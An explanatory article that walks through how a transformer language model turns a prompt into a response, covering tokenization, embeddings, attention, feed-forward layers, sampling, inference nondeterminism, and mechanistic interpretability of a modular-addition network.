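# How a language model turns a prompt into a response, and why the process is only partly explained

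## How does a prompt become vectors?

A language model is a computer program that takes in text and calculates how likely each word or word piece in a fixed vocabulary is to come next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on language models. The user's text is the prompt. The program picks a likely next piece, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation. The pieces it picks make up the response. Nearly all current language models use the transformer, a design from 2017.

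The model computes with vectors, which are fixed-length lists of numbers. One can picture a vector as a point, or an arrow to that point, in a space with thousands of dimensions. Each layer, or stage of the calculation, takes in one vector for each position in the text and passes on an updated set. OpenAI's GPT-3, a model from 2020, has 96 layers and uses vectors of 12,288 numbers, according to Made of Bugs' *Transformers for software engineers*, a walkthrough by an engineer on an interpretability team at the AI company Anthropic.

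A language model uses two kinds of numbers, called parameters and activations. The parameters, or weights, are set by training; GPT-3 has 175 billion of them. Training starts from random values and repeatedly adjusts them, over an enormous amount of text, to make the actual next piece of text slightly more probable. After training, the weights stay the same for every prompt. The activations are the numbers the model computes from each prompt.

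### One row for each token

Before a language model can process text, a separate program called the tokenizer splits it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In *Patterns and Messages*, McCormick ran the sentence "The baseball player hit a home run" through GPT-2, a small predecessor of GPT-3. The tokenizer split the sentence into seven tokens, one per word, and McCormick added an eighth at the front to mark the start of the text. Tokenizers usually split rarer words into several tokens.

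Developers choose the vocabulary of tokens before they train the model. A common method, byte-pair encoding, starts from single characters or bytes and repeatedly merges the pair that most often occurs side by side, until the vocabulary reaches the chosen size (about 50,000 tokens for GPT-2 and GPT-3). The tokens therefore depend on how often strings of characters occur, and only indirectly on meaning. GPT-2, for example, has separate tokens for "home", "Home", "HOME" and "home" with a space in front.

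Every token has a number. The standard textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025) gives the example "thanks for all the", which becomes 5, 4000, 10532 and 2224. These numbers are only labels, so token 4000 need not have anything in common with token 4001. The model uses them only to pick rows from a large table, the embedding matrix, which has one row, each a vector, for every token in the vocabulary. Here it copies rows 5, 4000, 10532 and 2224, which are the embeddings of the four tokens. Research papers often write this step as a matrix multiplication, which gives the same result as the lookup. In a model the size of GPT-3, the table holds about 614 million numbers, less than half a percent of the model's parameters.

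The rows of the embedding matrix are weights. They start out random, like the model's other weights, and training adjusts them, so tokens with similar uses tend to end up with similar rows. For each token in a prompt, the model copies the token's row, and the copy becomes the first activation at that position.

The lookup depends only on the token's number, so "bank" gets the same row in "the river bank" as in "a loan from the bank". Context comes in later, inside the layers, through an operation called attention that copies information from earlier positions to the current one. In an example from Jurafsky and Martin, someone walks along a pond and notices trees along the bank. Because "pond" comes before "bank", the layers can use it to determine which kind of bank is meant.

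Information in these models flows only forward through the text, so in "bank loan" the word "loan" cannot change anything at the position of "bank". McCormick makes this point about "The home run tied up the game", where the position of "home" never receives information from "run". McCormick also compared "home" in that sentence, as the first layer handles it, with the vocabulary. One component's version was closest to words like "pitchers" and "baseball", another's to "houses" and "residences", and a third's to "mortgage" and "investors". McCormick guesses that the model keeps several senses available so that one can be selected at later positions. The guess is based on one sentence in one small model, but it fits the fact that a model often has to process a word before it reaches the words that make its meaning clear.

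### How the model gets word order

"Dog bites man" and "man bites dog" use the same three rows of the embedding table, and attention alone does little to distinguish them. *Position Encoding in Transformers* (Li, 2026), a survey of methods for supplying word order, gives the basic result that if every position can draw on every other, shuffling the input shuffles the output in the same way. The forward-only rule, which lets each position draw only on itself and earlier positions, gives a language model some information about order but no precise measure of distance.

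GPT-2 and GPT-3 represent word order with a second table, which holds one learned vector for each position. The model adds the vector for position 3 to the third token's vector. The vector that enters the first layer for "bank" therefore depends on the word's place in the prompt, but still not on its neighbors. The table has a maximum length, and Jurafsky and Martin note that its last rows may be poorly trained because fewer training texts reach that far.

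The usual method now is rotary position encoding, which Su, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *RoFormer*, introduced. It adds nothing to the input vector and does its work inside attention. To decide how much to copy from an earlier position, attention compares two vectors computed from the activations: a query from the current position and a key from the earlier one. It multiplies them number by number and sums the results (the dot product), and a higher sum means more copying. Rotary encoding steps in just before this comparison. It splits the query and the key into pairs of numbers, treats each pair as an arrow on a flat surface, and turns the arrow by an angle proportional to the token's position. Write R(φ) for a turn by the angle φ, and let θ be the angle per position. For a query q at position m and a key k at position n,

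(R(mθ) q) · (R(nθ) k) = q · (R((n − m)θ) k).

The dot product of two arrows depends on their lengths and the angle between them, so turning both by the same amount doesn't change it. The positions m and n therefore affect the score only through their difference, n − m. For example, the same query and key get the same score at positions 5 and 3 as at 105 and 103.

A single pair would not be enough, because a rotating arrow returns to its starting point. At one radian per token, this takes about six tokens, so distances of one and seven are hard to tell apart. The pairs therefore turn at different speeds. In the classic setting, pair number r of a vector with d numbers turns by 10000^(−2r/d) radians per token, counting from r = 0. With d = 8, the four speeds are 1, 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001, and the slowest pair takes about 6,300 tokens to make a full turn. Li compares the pairs to a set of clocks,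 with fast ones for telling neighbors apart and slow ones for longer distances. Li also notes that rotary encoding does not guarantee that attention fades steadily with distance for a given query and key, a common misreading, because the underlying functions rise and fall.

Chen, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Matrix Implementation for Rotary Position Embedding*, call the method a core component of modern transformers, and Li's table of published designs shows it in the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. BLOOM instead subtracts a penalty that grows with distance, and Kimi K3 has no explicit position encoding and gets token order from another part of its architecture. *Where Position Matters* (2026) reports that some designs alternate rotary layers with layers that have no position encoding. OpenAI has not disclosed what GPT-4 uses, so the method can be called usual only among models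 whose developers publish the details.

### What "embedding" does and does not mean

The embeddings are the prompt in numerical form, not background material that the model combines with it. After the lookup, the layers receive only vectors and no text. The lookup loses no information as long as no two rows of the table are identical, because anyone with the table could match each vector back to its token. Any other information in a row comes from training and was there before the user typed the prompt.

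Some of the confusion probably comes from search, where "embedding" has a different use. Many chatbots can look things up in a collection of documents. A separate embedding model turns each passage into a single vector and does the same with the user's question. A program then finds the passages whose vectors are closest to the question's, and the system usually pastes those passages into the prompt as ordinary text. The language model's own tokenizer splits them into tokens, and the model looks up each token's vector in its own table, just as if the user had typed the text. This kind of system uses the search vectors only to choose passages and never passes them to the language model.

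Vectors can also enter a model without coming from words. A model that accepts pictures has an encoder that divides an image into patches and produces a vector for each patch, of the same length as a token's embedding. The patch vectors join the token vectors in one sequence, which the layers process together. A soft prompt is a set of extra input vectors that don't come from any text or image. Researchers keep all the model's weights fixed and train only the numbers in those vectors to make the model better at some task. *Your Model Already Knows Don't Teach It, Learn to Ask It* (2026), a paper from Carnegie Mellon University and Apple, used one to three such vectors per task to help a model locate objects in specialized images such as aerial photographs. The average score rose from 10.8 to 14.2 out of 100. To run the result on standard software, the researchers appended the trained vectors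 to the embedding matrix as extra rows. This works because the model handles a soft-prompt vector much like a token's embedding, even though its row has no word attached.

### Can anyone read a soft prompt?

One way to interpret a trained prompt is to find the token whose embedding is nearest to each of its vectors. *The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning* (2021) found that the five tokens nearest to a trained vector tend to have similar meanings, but that whole prompts, read in sequence this way, make little sense. Some of the nearest tokens seemed related to the subject of the training data. Prompts trained on a set of yes-or-no questions, about a fifth of them on nature and science, often had "science" and "technology" among their nearest tokens.

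Khashabi, Lyu and colleagues (2021), in *Prompt Waywardness*, tested how much a soft prompt's effect can differ from the meaning of its nearest words. They trained soft prompts for GPT-2 on five classification tasks while pulling the vectors toward a chosen text, either instructions for another task or a random sentence. On movie reviews, accuracy fell only from 92.4% to 91.9%, while the nearest words matched the chosen text almost perfectly. A prompt could thus sort reviews into positive and negative even though its nearest words spelled out an unrelated instruction. This mismatch was stronger in larger models. The nearest words alone therefore cannot establish what a soft prompt does. Ordinary training may not produce such mismatches, though, because the researchers built these prompts to mislead.

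Patel, Wang and colleagues (2025) report in *Towards Interpretable Soft Prompts* that the words nearest to the trained vectors are gibberish, and that using those words as the prompt loses the whole improvement from training. They suggest two reasons. Token embeddings are so sparse in a space of this size that a trained vector usually lies far from all of them, so rounding it to the nearest one discards much of it. The model is also trained only on the embeddings of real tokens, so nothing forces it to behave smoothly between them.

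That last claim looks too strong as a general rule. In the object-location experiments, *Your Model Already Knows Don't Teach It, Learn to Ask It* reports that replacing each trained vector with its nearest token kept about a third of the gain on six of eight datasets. On the other two, the score fell below that of the model with no soft prompt. These figures come from single training runs, and repeat runs varied by 28% on average, so "a third" is rough. The same researchers also ran a cleaner test, in which they trained ten vectors at a time to make a small model add or multiply numbers. With these prompts, the model answered 86 to 100% of problems correctly. Yet all 40 vectors, across four versions of the task, had the same nearest token, a rare musical symbol, so the nearest token did not show whether a vector had been trained for addition or multiplication.

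Other methods recover more. *Eliciting Textual Descriptions from Representations of Continuous Prompts* (Ramati, Gottesman and Geva, 2024) had the model itself describe the task from its internal vectors for the soft prompt, and the descriptions were often accurate. *Learning to Translate from Soft to Hard LLM Prompts* (Kongsomjit, Goyal and Whitehill, 2026) trained a second model to translate soft prompts into sentences. When used as prompts, the translations kept 32% of the original performance on average. So words can partly express what the vectors hold, but matching the vectors one by one to the vocabulary recovers it poorly.

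Each ordinary token embedding has a word as its label, which makes it look easier to understand than it is. The label identifies a row in the embedding table but does not explain the 12,288 numbers in that row. No engineer chose those numbers, and training shaped them only by their usefulness for predicting text. Made of Bugs compares this to taking apart a large program without its source code, where one can follow every step and still have to work out what the program is doing. Anyone with a model's files can compute the first vectors from the typed text, but it is still an open question what the learned numbers mean in terms that would explain the response.

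## How do the vectors become the next word?

A forward pass runs the prompt's vectors through all the layers once and produces a probability for every token in the vocabulary. The vector at each position starts as the token's embedding. Each layer adds to it, and researchers call the running total the residual stream. The vector has the same length at every layer, so developers can stack many layers of the same design. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, for example, has 126 layers and a stream of 16,384 numbers at each position, according to Jurafsky and Martin.

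A layer has two parts: attention, and then a feed-forward network, or MLP, which processes each position by itself. If x is the vector at one position, the layer computes

y = x + Attention(Norm(x))

new x = y + FFN(Norm(y)).

Attention also uses the vectors at earlier positions, which the first formula omits for brevity. Each formula adds a component's output to the old vector.

Norm stands for normalization, a rescaling step that keeps the numbers in a range where training works well. The classic version, LayerNorm, subtracts the mean μ of the vector's numbers and divides by their standard deviation σ. It then multiplies each number by a learned gain γ and adds a learned offset β:

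LayerNorm(x) = γ (x − μ) / σ + β.

Before the gain and offset are applied, this turns (3, 5, 7, 9) into about (−1.34, −0.45, 0.45, 1.34). Many newer models use a simpler version, RMSNorm, which doesn't subtract the mean or add an offset, and divides by the root mean square of the numbers. It turns the same vector into about (0.47, 0.78, 1.09, 1.41). Most current designs normalize only the copy that goes into attention or the feed-forward network and leave the stream itself unchanged.

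### How attention moves information

Attention is the only operation in the model that moves information between positions. Each layer has many attention heads that work in parallel; GPT-3 has 96 per layer. A head has four learned matrices. It multiplies the normalized vector at each position by three of them to get a query, a key and a value:

q = x W_Q,  k = x W_K,  v = x W_V.

In GPT-3 each of these has 128 numbers. The value is what the head copies, in an amount set by the query and the key. For the current position i and any position j up to and including i, the head computes a score,

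s_ij = q_i · k_j / √d,

where d is the length of the query. Without the division, the dot products of long vectors could become so large that they disrupt training.

The next step, softmax, turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1:

α_ij = exp(s_ij) / (exp(s_i1) + exp(s_i2) + … + exp(s_ii)).

Because of the exponential, a score that is higher by 1 gets about 2.7 times the weight. The head then adds up the values in proportion to their weights, and the fourth matrix converts the result back to the length of the residual stream:

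output_i = (α_i1 v_1 + α_i2 v_2 + … + α_ii v_i) W_O.

For speed, programs usually calculate the scores for all pairs of positions in one matrix multiplication, including pairs in which j comes after i. A step called the causal mask then enforces the forward-only rule by replacing the scores for those pairs with minus infinity. The exponential of minus infinity is zero, so later tokens get no weight. The number of remaining pairs grows roughly with the square of the text's length. For every head in every layer, a prompt of 1,000 tokens has about half a million pairs, and one of 10,000 tokens has about 50 million.

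Jurafsky and Martin illustrate the process with the unfinished sentence "The chicken didn't cross the road because it". When the model processes "it", attention might put most of its weight on "chicken" and "road", because the word could refer to either.

Textbooks usually describe an attention layer as joining the outputs of its heads end to end and multiplying the result by one large matrix. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) showed that this is the same as letting each head add its output to the stream separately. The paper also split the work of a head into two independent parts, which researchers can study separately. W_Q and W_K determine which positions the head copies from, while W_V and W_O determine what it copies and how the copy changes the stream.

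### What the feed-forward network adds

The feed-forward network uses the same weights at every position and has no access to the other positions. Its classic form is

FFN(x) = max(0, x W₁ + b₁) W₂ + b₂.

The function max(0, z), known as ReLU, keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. The matrices hide a simple structure, which Made of Bugs brings out by treating the network as a list of neurons. Each neuron has an input vector and an output vector, both fixed by training. The neuron takes the dot product of x with its input vector, adds a bias, applies ReLU, and multiplies its output vector by the resulting number. The network adds up these scaled output vectors. A single neuron therefore does very little, and the complexity comes from their number. GPT-3 has 49,152 neurons in each layer, or about 4.7 million in all, and its feed-forward networks hold about two-thirds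 of its parameters. (It uses a smoothed relative of ReLU.)

Without ReLU or a similar nonlinear function between them, the two matrix multiplications would be equivalent to one, and the network could only apply a fixed linear map to its input. ReLU replaces negative values with zero, so a neuron can output zero until several properties of the input occur together.

Many newer models, including those of the Llama and Qwen families, use a gated form called SwiGLU:

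FFN(x) = (Swish(x W_gate) ⊙ x W_up) W_down,  with Swish(z) = z / (1 + e^(−z)).

The symbol ⊙ means multiplying two vectors number by number. Each neuron now has two input vectors, one of which is called the gate vector. The neuron applies Swish to its dot product with the gate vector, multiplies the result by its dot product with the other input vector, and scales its output vector by that number. Suppose the dot product with the gate vector is 2 and the other dot product is −0.5. Swish(2) is about 1.76, so the neuron adds −0.88 times its output vector. This amounts to subtracting the output vector, which a ReLU neuron can't do. If the dot product with the gate vector were −6 instead, Swish would be close to zero and the neuron would add almost nothing.

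Some of the largest models use mixture-of-experts layers, which replace the single feed-forward network with many smaller ones called experts. A routing step picks a few experts for each token, and the layer combines their outputs. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes one such model. The larger version has 1.6 trillion parameters but uses only 49 billion of them, about 3%, for any one token. In most layers, the choice of experts depends on the token's current vector, but in the first few, a fixed formula picks them from the token's number alone.

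### From the last vector to a probability

After the last layer, the model normalizes the vectors once more. To predict the next token it needs only the vector at the final position, which by then can hold information from the whole prompt. The unembedding matrix has one vector u_t for every token t in the vocabulary, and the dot product with the final vector gives that token's score, or logit:

logit_t = u_t · Norm(x).

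Jurafsky and Martin note that models commonly reuse the embedding matrix at this step, so the same row represents a token at the input and scores it at the output. The model calculates each token's score, called a logit, independently of the others. A softmax over all the logits then gives each token's probability.

Jurafsky and Martin work through this for "So long and thanks for" with a vocabulary of only four words. Logits of 1.2 for "all", 0.9 for "the", 0.1 for "your" and −0.5 for "that" become probabilities of 44%, 33%, 15% and 8%. Only the differences between logits affect the probabilities, so adding 5 to all four would leave them unchanged.

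### A forward pass small enough to do by hand

A toy model with two numbers per vector goes through the same steps. It has one attention head and one neuron, no position encoding and no normalization, and its weights are hand-made to keep the arithmetic short. The prompt is "web legs", and the possible next tokens are "8" and "6", the number of legs of a spider and of an ant. The embeddings are

web = (1, 0),  ant = (−1, 0),  legs = (0, 1).

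At "legs" the query is (2, 0), and the keys and values equal the embeddings. The dot product of the query with the key for "web" is 2, and with the key for "legs" it is 0. Dividing by √2 gives scores of 1.41 and 0, and softmax turns them into weights of 0.80 and 0.20. The head's output is therefore

0.80 × (1, 0) + 0.20 × (0, 1) = (0.80, 0.20).

Adding this to the embedding of "legs" changes the stream from (0, 1) to (0.80, 1.20). The position of "legs" now holds information about the web.

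The neuron computes max(0, x + y − 1.5), where x and y are the two numbers in the stream. Here that is 0.80 + 1.20 − 1.5 = 0.5. Its output vector is (2, 0), so it adds 0.5 × (2, 0) = (1, 0), and the stream becomes (1.80, 1.20).

The unembedding vectors are (1, 0) for "8" and (0, 1) for "6", so the logits are 1.80 and 1.20. Softmax gives "8" a probability of 65%. Without the neuron, the logits would be 0.80 and 1.20, and "6" would be more likely because the probability of "8" would fall to 40%.

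For "ant legs", the score for the first word is −1.41, and the weights are 0.20 for "ant" and 0.80 for "legs". The head outputs (−0.20, 0.80), which moves the stream to (−0.20, 1.80). The neuron fires weakly, at 0.11, and adds (0.22, 0). The final vector is (0.02, 1.80), which gives "6" a probability of 86%.

The model's answer comes from where the vectors point and how the head and the neuron combine them. No single weight contains the rule "if web, then 8", but in a model this small, a reader can still work out the rule from the numbers.

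### A sum whose parts depend on each other

Because every component adds to the stream, the final vector is a sum of contributions. For "web legs" the sum looks like this:

| Source | Adds to the vector | Adds to the logit of "8" | Adds to the logit of "6" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding of "legs" | (0, 1) | 0 | 1 |
| Attention head | (0.80, 0.20) | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| Neuron | (1, 0) | 1 | 0 |
| Total | (1.80, 1.20) | 1.80 | 1.20 |

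Each logit in a full-size model can be split into a sum in the same way, except that the final normalization divides the vector by a number that depends on all the contributions together. Once a researcher has recorded that number for a particular run, each logit is again an exact sum. In GPT-3, the sum has a term for each of 9,216 attention heads and about 4.7 million neurons, plus the embedding and some constants.

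Even the embedding's own term can matter in a real model. Elhage and colleagues call its route to the output the direct path because it skips all the layers. The term can only reflect which token tends to follow the current one, such as "Obama" after "Barack".

The contributions in the table are not independent. The attention head's own row favors "8" by 0.6. Without the head's output, the stream at "legs" stays at (0, 1), and the neuron computes max(0, 0 + 1 − 1.5) = 0, so the neuron's contribution disappears too. The logits become 0 for "8" and 1 for "6", and the probability of "8" falls to 27%. The gap between the logits moves by 1.6, from 0.6 in favor of "8" to 1 in favor of "6". The head's row leaves out the part of its effect that comes through the neuron, which is most of this change.

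This happens throughout a real model. A change in an early layer alters the queries and keys of later heads, and therefore their attention weights. It can also switch later neurons on or off. Because softmax, ReLU and normalization are nonlinear, the combined effect of two changes can differ from the sum of their separate effects. Contributions can also cancel out. Information stays in the stream unless a later component removes it, and Elhage and colleagues found hints that some neurons and heads remove information by adding its negative. A large contribution from an early layer may therefore have no influence on the output.

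Some recent designs also depart from plain addition. DeepSeek-V4 widens the residual stream into several parallel copies and mixes them at every layer:

X_new = B X + C F(A X).

X is the set of copies and F is the layer's usual computation. The matrix A combines the copies into one input for the layer, C distributes the layer's output among the copies, and B mixes the old copies with each other. The entries of B are never negative, and each of its rows and columns adds up to 1, which keeps the stream from growing out of control. The model calculates A, B and C partly from the current stream. The model's final vector is still a sum of contributions, but they have been mixed using weights that vary with the prompt.

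### How the model chooses a token and goes on

The forward pass ends with probabilities, and a separate step picks a token. Greedy decoding always picks the most probable one. Jurafsky and Martin write that this tends to produce generic and repetitive text, so most systems use sampling, which picks a token at random in proportion to the probabilities. In their example, a program could draw a random number between 0 and 1 and choose "all" if it is below 0.44, "the" if it is between 0.44 and 0.77, and so on.

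Pure sampling has the opposite problem. A vocabulary contains many thousands of unlikely tokens, and together they come up often enough to produce strange sentences. The usual remedy is a setting called temperature, τ, which divides the logits before the softmax:

probabilities = softmax(logits / τ).

A temperature below 1 widens the differences between logits and favors the most likely tokens. In the four-word example, "all" rises from 44% to 59% at a temperature of 0.5 and to 95% at 0.1. At 10, it falls to 27%, and the four words are almost equally likely. The logits can't be divided by zero, so programs use greedy decoding when the temperature is set to zero.

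Two other methods exclude unlikely tokens. Top-k sampling keeps a fixed number of the most probable tokens and rescales their probabilities to add up to 1. With k = 2, "all" would get 57% and "the" 43%. Top-p sampling keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities reach a chosen total. With a total of 90%, it would keep "all", "the" and "your", which together have 92%. It keeps more tokens when the model's probabilities are spread out than when one continuation is nearly certain.

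The program then appends the chosen token to the text and runs the model again. If the program chooses "all" after "So long and thanks for", the next forward pass processes "So long and thanks for all" and produces a new set of probabilities, in which "the" has 77%. This repeats until the model produces a special token that marks the end of the response or the text reaches a length limit. The model processes its own earlier output the same way as the user's words, as tokens in the sequence.

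In a chatbot, the sequence also contains text the user did not type. The developer's software puts a system prompt in front, with instructions on tone and behavior, and adds markers that show who is speaking. The system prompt of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 is about 1,700 words long, according to Jurafsky and Martin. Two people who type the same question into different products may therefore give the model quite different inputs.

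Under the forward-only rule, the keys and values at earlier positions never change. The program stores them in memory, in the KV cache, so that it doesn't have to recompute them. For each new token, it computes one query, key and value per head, and compares the query with the stored keys. This saves time but uses a lot of memory. A model with GPT-3's dimensions stores about 2.4 million numbers per token. Much recent design work goes into shrinking the cache. At a length of one million tokens, the larger version of DeepSeek-V4 needs 10% as much cache as its predecessor, DeepSeek-V3.2.

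With exact arithmetic, the cache would not affect the response, because the program could rebuild the same cache from the tokens at any time. But real computers round their numbers, so the cache can affect the response.

### Why the same prompt can give different responses

At ordinary temperatures, responses vary because the program draws random numbers. Fixing the seed, the number that starts the random number generator, makes the draws repeatable, but as *The Token Not Taken* (2026) points out, the probabilities themselves can still differ slightly between runs. Mathematically, greedy decoding gives the same text every time because it uses no random draws, and Jurafsky and Martin describe it as deterministic, but it usually isn't deterministic on a chatbot's servers.

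*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab in September 2025, measured the variation. The company ran Qwen3-235B, a large open model, 1,000 times at temperature zero with the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman", generating 1,000 tokens each time. The runs produced 80 different texts, and the most common one occurred only 78 times. All the responses shared the same first 102 tokens, ending with "Feynman was born on May 11, 1918, in". The next words were "Queens, New York" in 992 responses and "New York City" in the other 8.

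The variation starts with rounding. Computers store numbers with a limited number of digits, so the order of additions can change the result. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0, because the first sum is rounded to 10²⁰, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1. A forward pass contains a huge number of additions, and doing them in a different order gives slightly different logits. If the top two tokens are nearly tied, a tiny difference can swap them. The swapped token then becomes part of the input for the tokens that follow, so the two responses can end up very different.

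Researchers have disagreed about why the order of additions changes. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) attributes it to the scheduling of parallel threads on the graphics processors (GPUs) that run the models. Thinking Machines Lab argues that this common explanation is wrong for a forward pass. When it repeated the same matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a GPU, every result was identical to the last bit. The order depends instead on the batch, the group of requests that a server processes together. For example, the software may split one long sum among several processor cores when the batch is small, to keep them all busy, and leave the sum on one core when the batch is large. The size of the batch depends on how many other people are using the service at that moment, so their number can affect the rounding, although their text does not enter the response.

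The company then tested this explanation by rewriting the relevant operations so that the order of additions no longer depended on the batch size. All 1,000 responses were then identical, which is strong evidence for the explanation.

*Same Probe, Different Numbers* (Khatri, 2026) measured how often changing only the batch size changes the output. Three small open models continued short texts such as film reviews and text messages. In bfloat16, a common number format that keeps only two or three significant digits, changing the batch size changed the first token for 2.1% of the texts. By the 20th token, 25% of the pairs of runs were on different tokens. In float16, which is about eight times as precise, the figures were 0.4% and 3.6%. In float32, which is far more precise than either, none of the 5,610 texts per model diverged.

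The effects can be much larger in models that write out long chains of reasoning before answering, because each extra token is another chance for a near-tie. Yuan and colleagues ran four models with greedy decoding under 12 combinations of GPU type, number of GPUs and batch size. In one run, a model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%, while in another it gave "have" 46.65% and "know" 46.64%. For one small reasoning model in bfloat16, accuracy on problems from AIME, a mathematics competition, had a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points across the 12 setups, and the length of its responses varied by about 9,000 tokens. The test has only 30 problems, so each is worth more than 3 percentage points, but the same model showed no variation in float32.

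Near-ties also limit how fully anyone can explain why a particular word appears in a response. The prompt and the weights explain why "Queens" and "New York City" were both likely continuations, but because they were identical for all 1,000 responses, they can't explain why 8 continued with "New York City". That depended on rounding, which varied with how busy the server was.

Developers can remove the dependence on batch size, but this slows the system. In Thinking Machines Lab's test, a server took 42 seconds instead of 26 to answer 1,000 requests with the new software, which the company had not fully optimized. DeepSeek built similar software for DeepSeek-V4. Many systems still lack it, and *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (November 2026) describes the same token swaps at temperature zero. Different hardware can also change the result. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference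 Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) notes that Thinking Machines Lab's method gives repeatable results on one type of GPU but not across types, and proposes restricting the arithmetic to operations that round the same way on all of them.

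## If every calculation is visible, what is left to explain?

Anyone who has a model's weights can record every number in a forward pass and check every multiplication. For the "web legs" model, such a record is nearly an explanation. For GPT-3, the record for a single token would contain millions of activations. It would be completely accurate, but if one word of the prompt changed, nobody could use the record to predict what the model would write without running it again.

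In the blog post *The Model, the Mind, and the Brain*, Henry (2026) points out that the common description of language models as black boxes mixes two claims, that nobody can look inside and that nobody fully understands what is there. When the weights are available, only the second claim is true. Henry compares this to *C. elegans*, a worm with 302 neurons. Biologists have had its complete wiring diagram since the 1980s and still argue about what the wiring does.

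### What an explanation should provide

An explanation should be much shorter than the full record of the model's calculations and use concepts people can follow. It should also correctly predict the model's output on new inputs and how the output changes when someone alters part of the model.

Mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to reverse engineer trained networks, has similar standards. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) defines understanding as the ability to use knowledge of a network's mechanisms to predict its behavior, even on arbitrary inputs, or to achieve other practical goals, such as controlling it. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi) requires explanations to be causal and falsifiable, which rules out descriptions that merely sound right.

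### Three questions in one

Suppose a chatbot answers "8" when a user asks how many legs a web-spinning animal has. "Why did it say that?" could mean three things:

- **Which parts of the prompt mattered?** Probably "web" and "legs". One can check by changing words and watching the answer.
- **What algorithm ran?** The model may have gone from "web" to "spider" and from there to "8", or it may have stored a direct link between webs, legs and "8". The same words matter in both cases, so the answer to the first question doesn't settle this one.
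- **Why did training produce that algorithm?** The answer depends on the training text and on how training adjusted the weights. A record of the forward pass contains neither.

Sharkey and colleagues trace the question about the prompt to earlier research on methods for scoring how much each part of an input contributed to a decision. Mechanistic interpretability developed around the question about the algorithm, and its researchers usually study how a model solves a whole class of problems.

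### Testing an explanation by changing parts

Researchers test a claim about an algorithm by changing an activation during a run and letting the rest of the forward pass continue. This is called an intervention. The "web legs" model is small enough to show the three main kinds of intervention with numbers.

Ablation removes an activation, usually by setting it to zero or to its average over many inputs. The earlier calculation without the attention head's output was an ablation. It cut the probability of "8" from 65% to 27%, which shows that the answer depends on the head but not what information the head provides. Finding no change can also mislead, because if two heads copied the same information, removing just one might make little difference. Setting an activation to zero may also put the model in a state that never occurs in normal use, and the damage may come from that unusual state.

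Patching replaces an activation with the one from a different prompt. Patching the head's output from "ant legs" into the run on "web legs" lowers the probability of "8" to 14%, exactly its probability after "ant legs". The head therefore carries everything that distinguishes the two prompts. Patching only the neuron's activation lowers it to 46%, so the neuron carries part of the difference. These results hold only for this pair of prompts, and they don't show how the model handles "legs", which is in both.

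Steering adds a chosen vector to an activation. Adding (1, 0) to the stream after the head in "ant legs" raises the probability of "8" from 14% to 77%, so this direction can produce "8". That doesn't prove the model normally uses it. In any model, adding enough of the unembedding vector for "8" just before the output makes "8" more likely, whatever algorithm usually produces it.

### A network that adds by turning a circle

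The best-known success is with a small network that does modular addition, which works like a clock. Three hours after 10 o'clock is 1 o'clock, because the count starts again after 12. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer to add numbers from 0 to 112 in this way, with the count returning to 0 after 112. The network has four attention heads, 512 neurons and roughly 225,000 weights. They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. At first it only memorized them, but after about 10,000 passes through the data it also got nearly all the other pairs right. Researchers call this delayed jump in accuracy grokking.

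The researchers had every weight from the start, but the weights did not show at a glance how the network added. It turned out to use two identities from school trigonometry:

cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y

sin(x + y) = sin x cos y + cos x sin y.

On a clock face, each hour is 30°, so 10 is at 300° and 3 is at 90°. The cosine and sine are 0.5 and −0.87 for 300°, and 0 and 1 for 90°. The identities give

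cos(300° + 90°) = 0.5 × 0 − (−0.87) × 1 = 0.87

sin(300° + 90°) = (−0.87) × 0 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.5.

These are the cosine and sine of 30°, the angle for 1 o'clock. No step subtracts 12, because a full turn around the circle leads back to the same point.

The network does the same on a circle with 113 points. Its embedding matrix turns each number a into cos(wa) and sin(wa), where w is 2πk/113 and the frequency k is a whole number. The attention heads and neurons combine these values into the cosine and sine of w(a + b). The final matrices then give every candidate answer c the score cos(w(a + b − c)), which reaches its maximum of 1 when c is correct.

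With one frequency, the closest wrong answer is only 3.2° away and scores 0.998, so the network adds the scores from five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. A wrong answer that is close on one circle is usually far on another. If all five count equally, the correct answer scores 5 and no other answer scores more than 2.6.

Nanda and colleagues first noticed that the embeddings and activations rise and fall in regular waves as the input numbers increase. They then found that the neurons' activations contain the sums predicted by the identities. These terms accounted for 93 to 98% of the variation along the relevant directions. Scores of the form cos(w(a + b − c)) accounted for 95% of the variation in the logits.

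Ablations gave the strongest evidence. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the logits made the network perform much worse. Removing everything except the five frequencies cut its loss (the measure of error used in training) by 70%. Removing the ten directions in the neurons' activations that carry the five cosines and sines made the network perform worse than random guessing.

This explanation does well on all three standards. A few formulas replace a very large table of numbers, they apply to pairs outside the training data, and they correctly predict which changes do damage. But *Modular addition without black-boxes* (Yip, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) points out that the analysis described what goes into the feed-forward network and what comes out, but not how its neurons turn one into the other.

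### The same task, a different algorithm

*The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) found that similar networks can add in another way. The paper calls the earlier method the Clock and this one the Pizza. The Pizza takes the midpoint between the two numbers' positions on the circle. For 10 and 3 on a clock face, the midpoint is (0.25, 0.07), at an angle of 15°. Doubling the angle gives 30°, or 1 o'clock. All pairs with the same sum have midpoints on the same line through the center, and these lines divide the circle into slices like a pizza.

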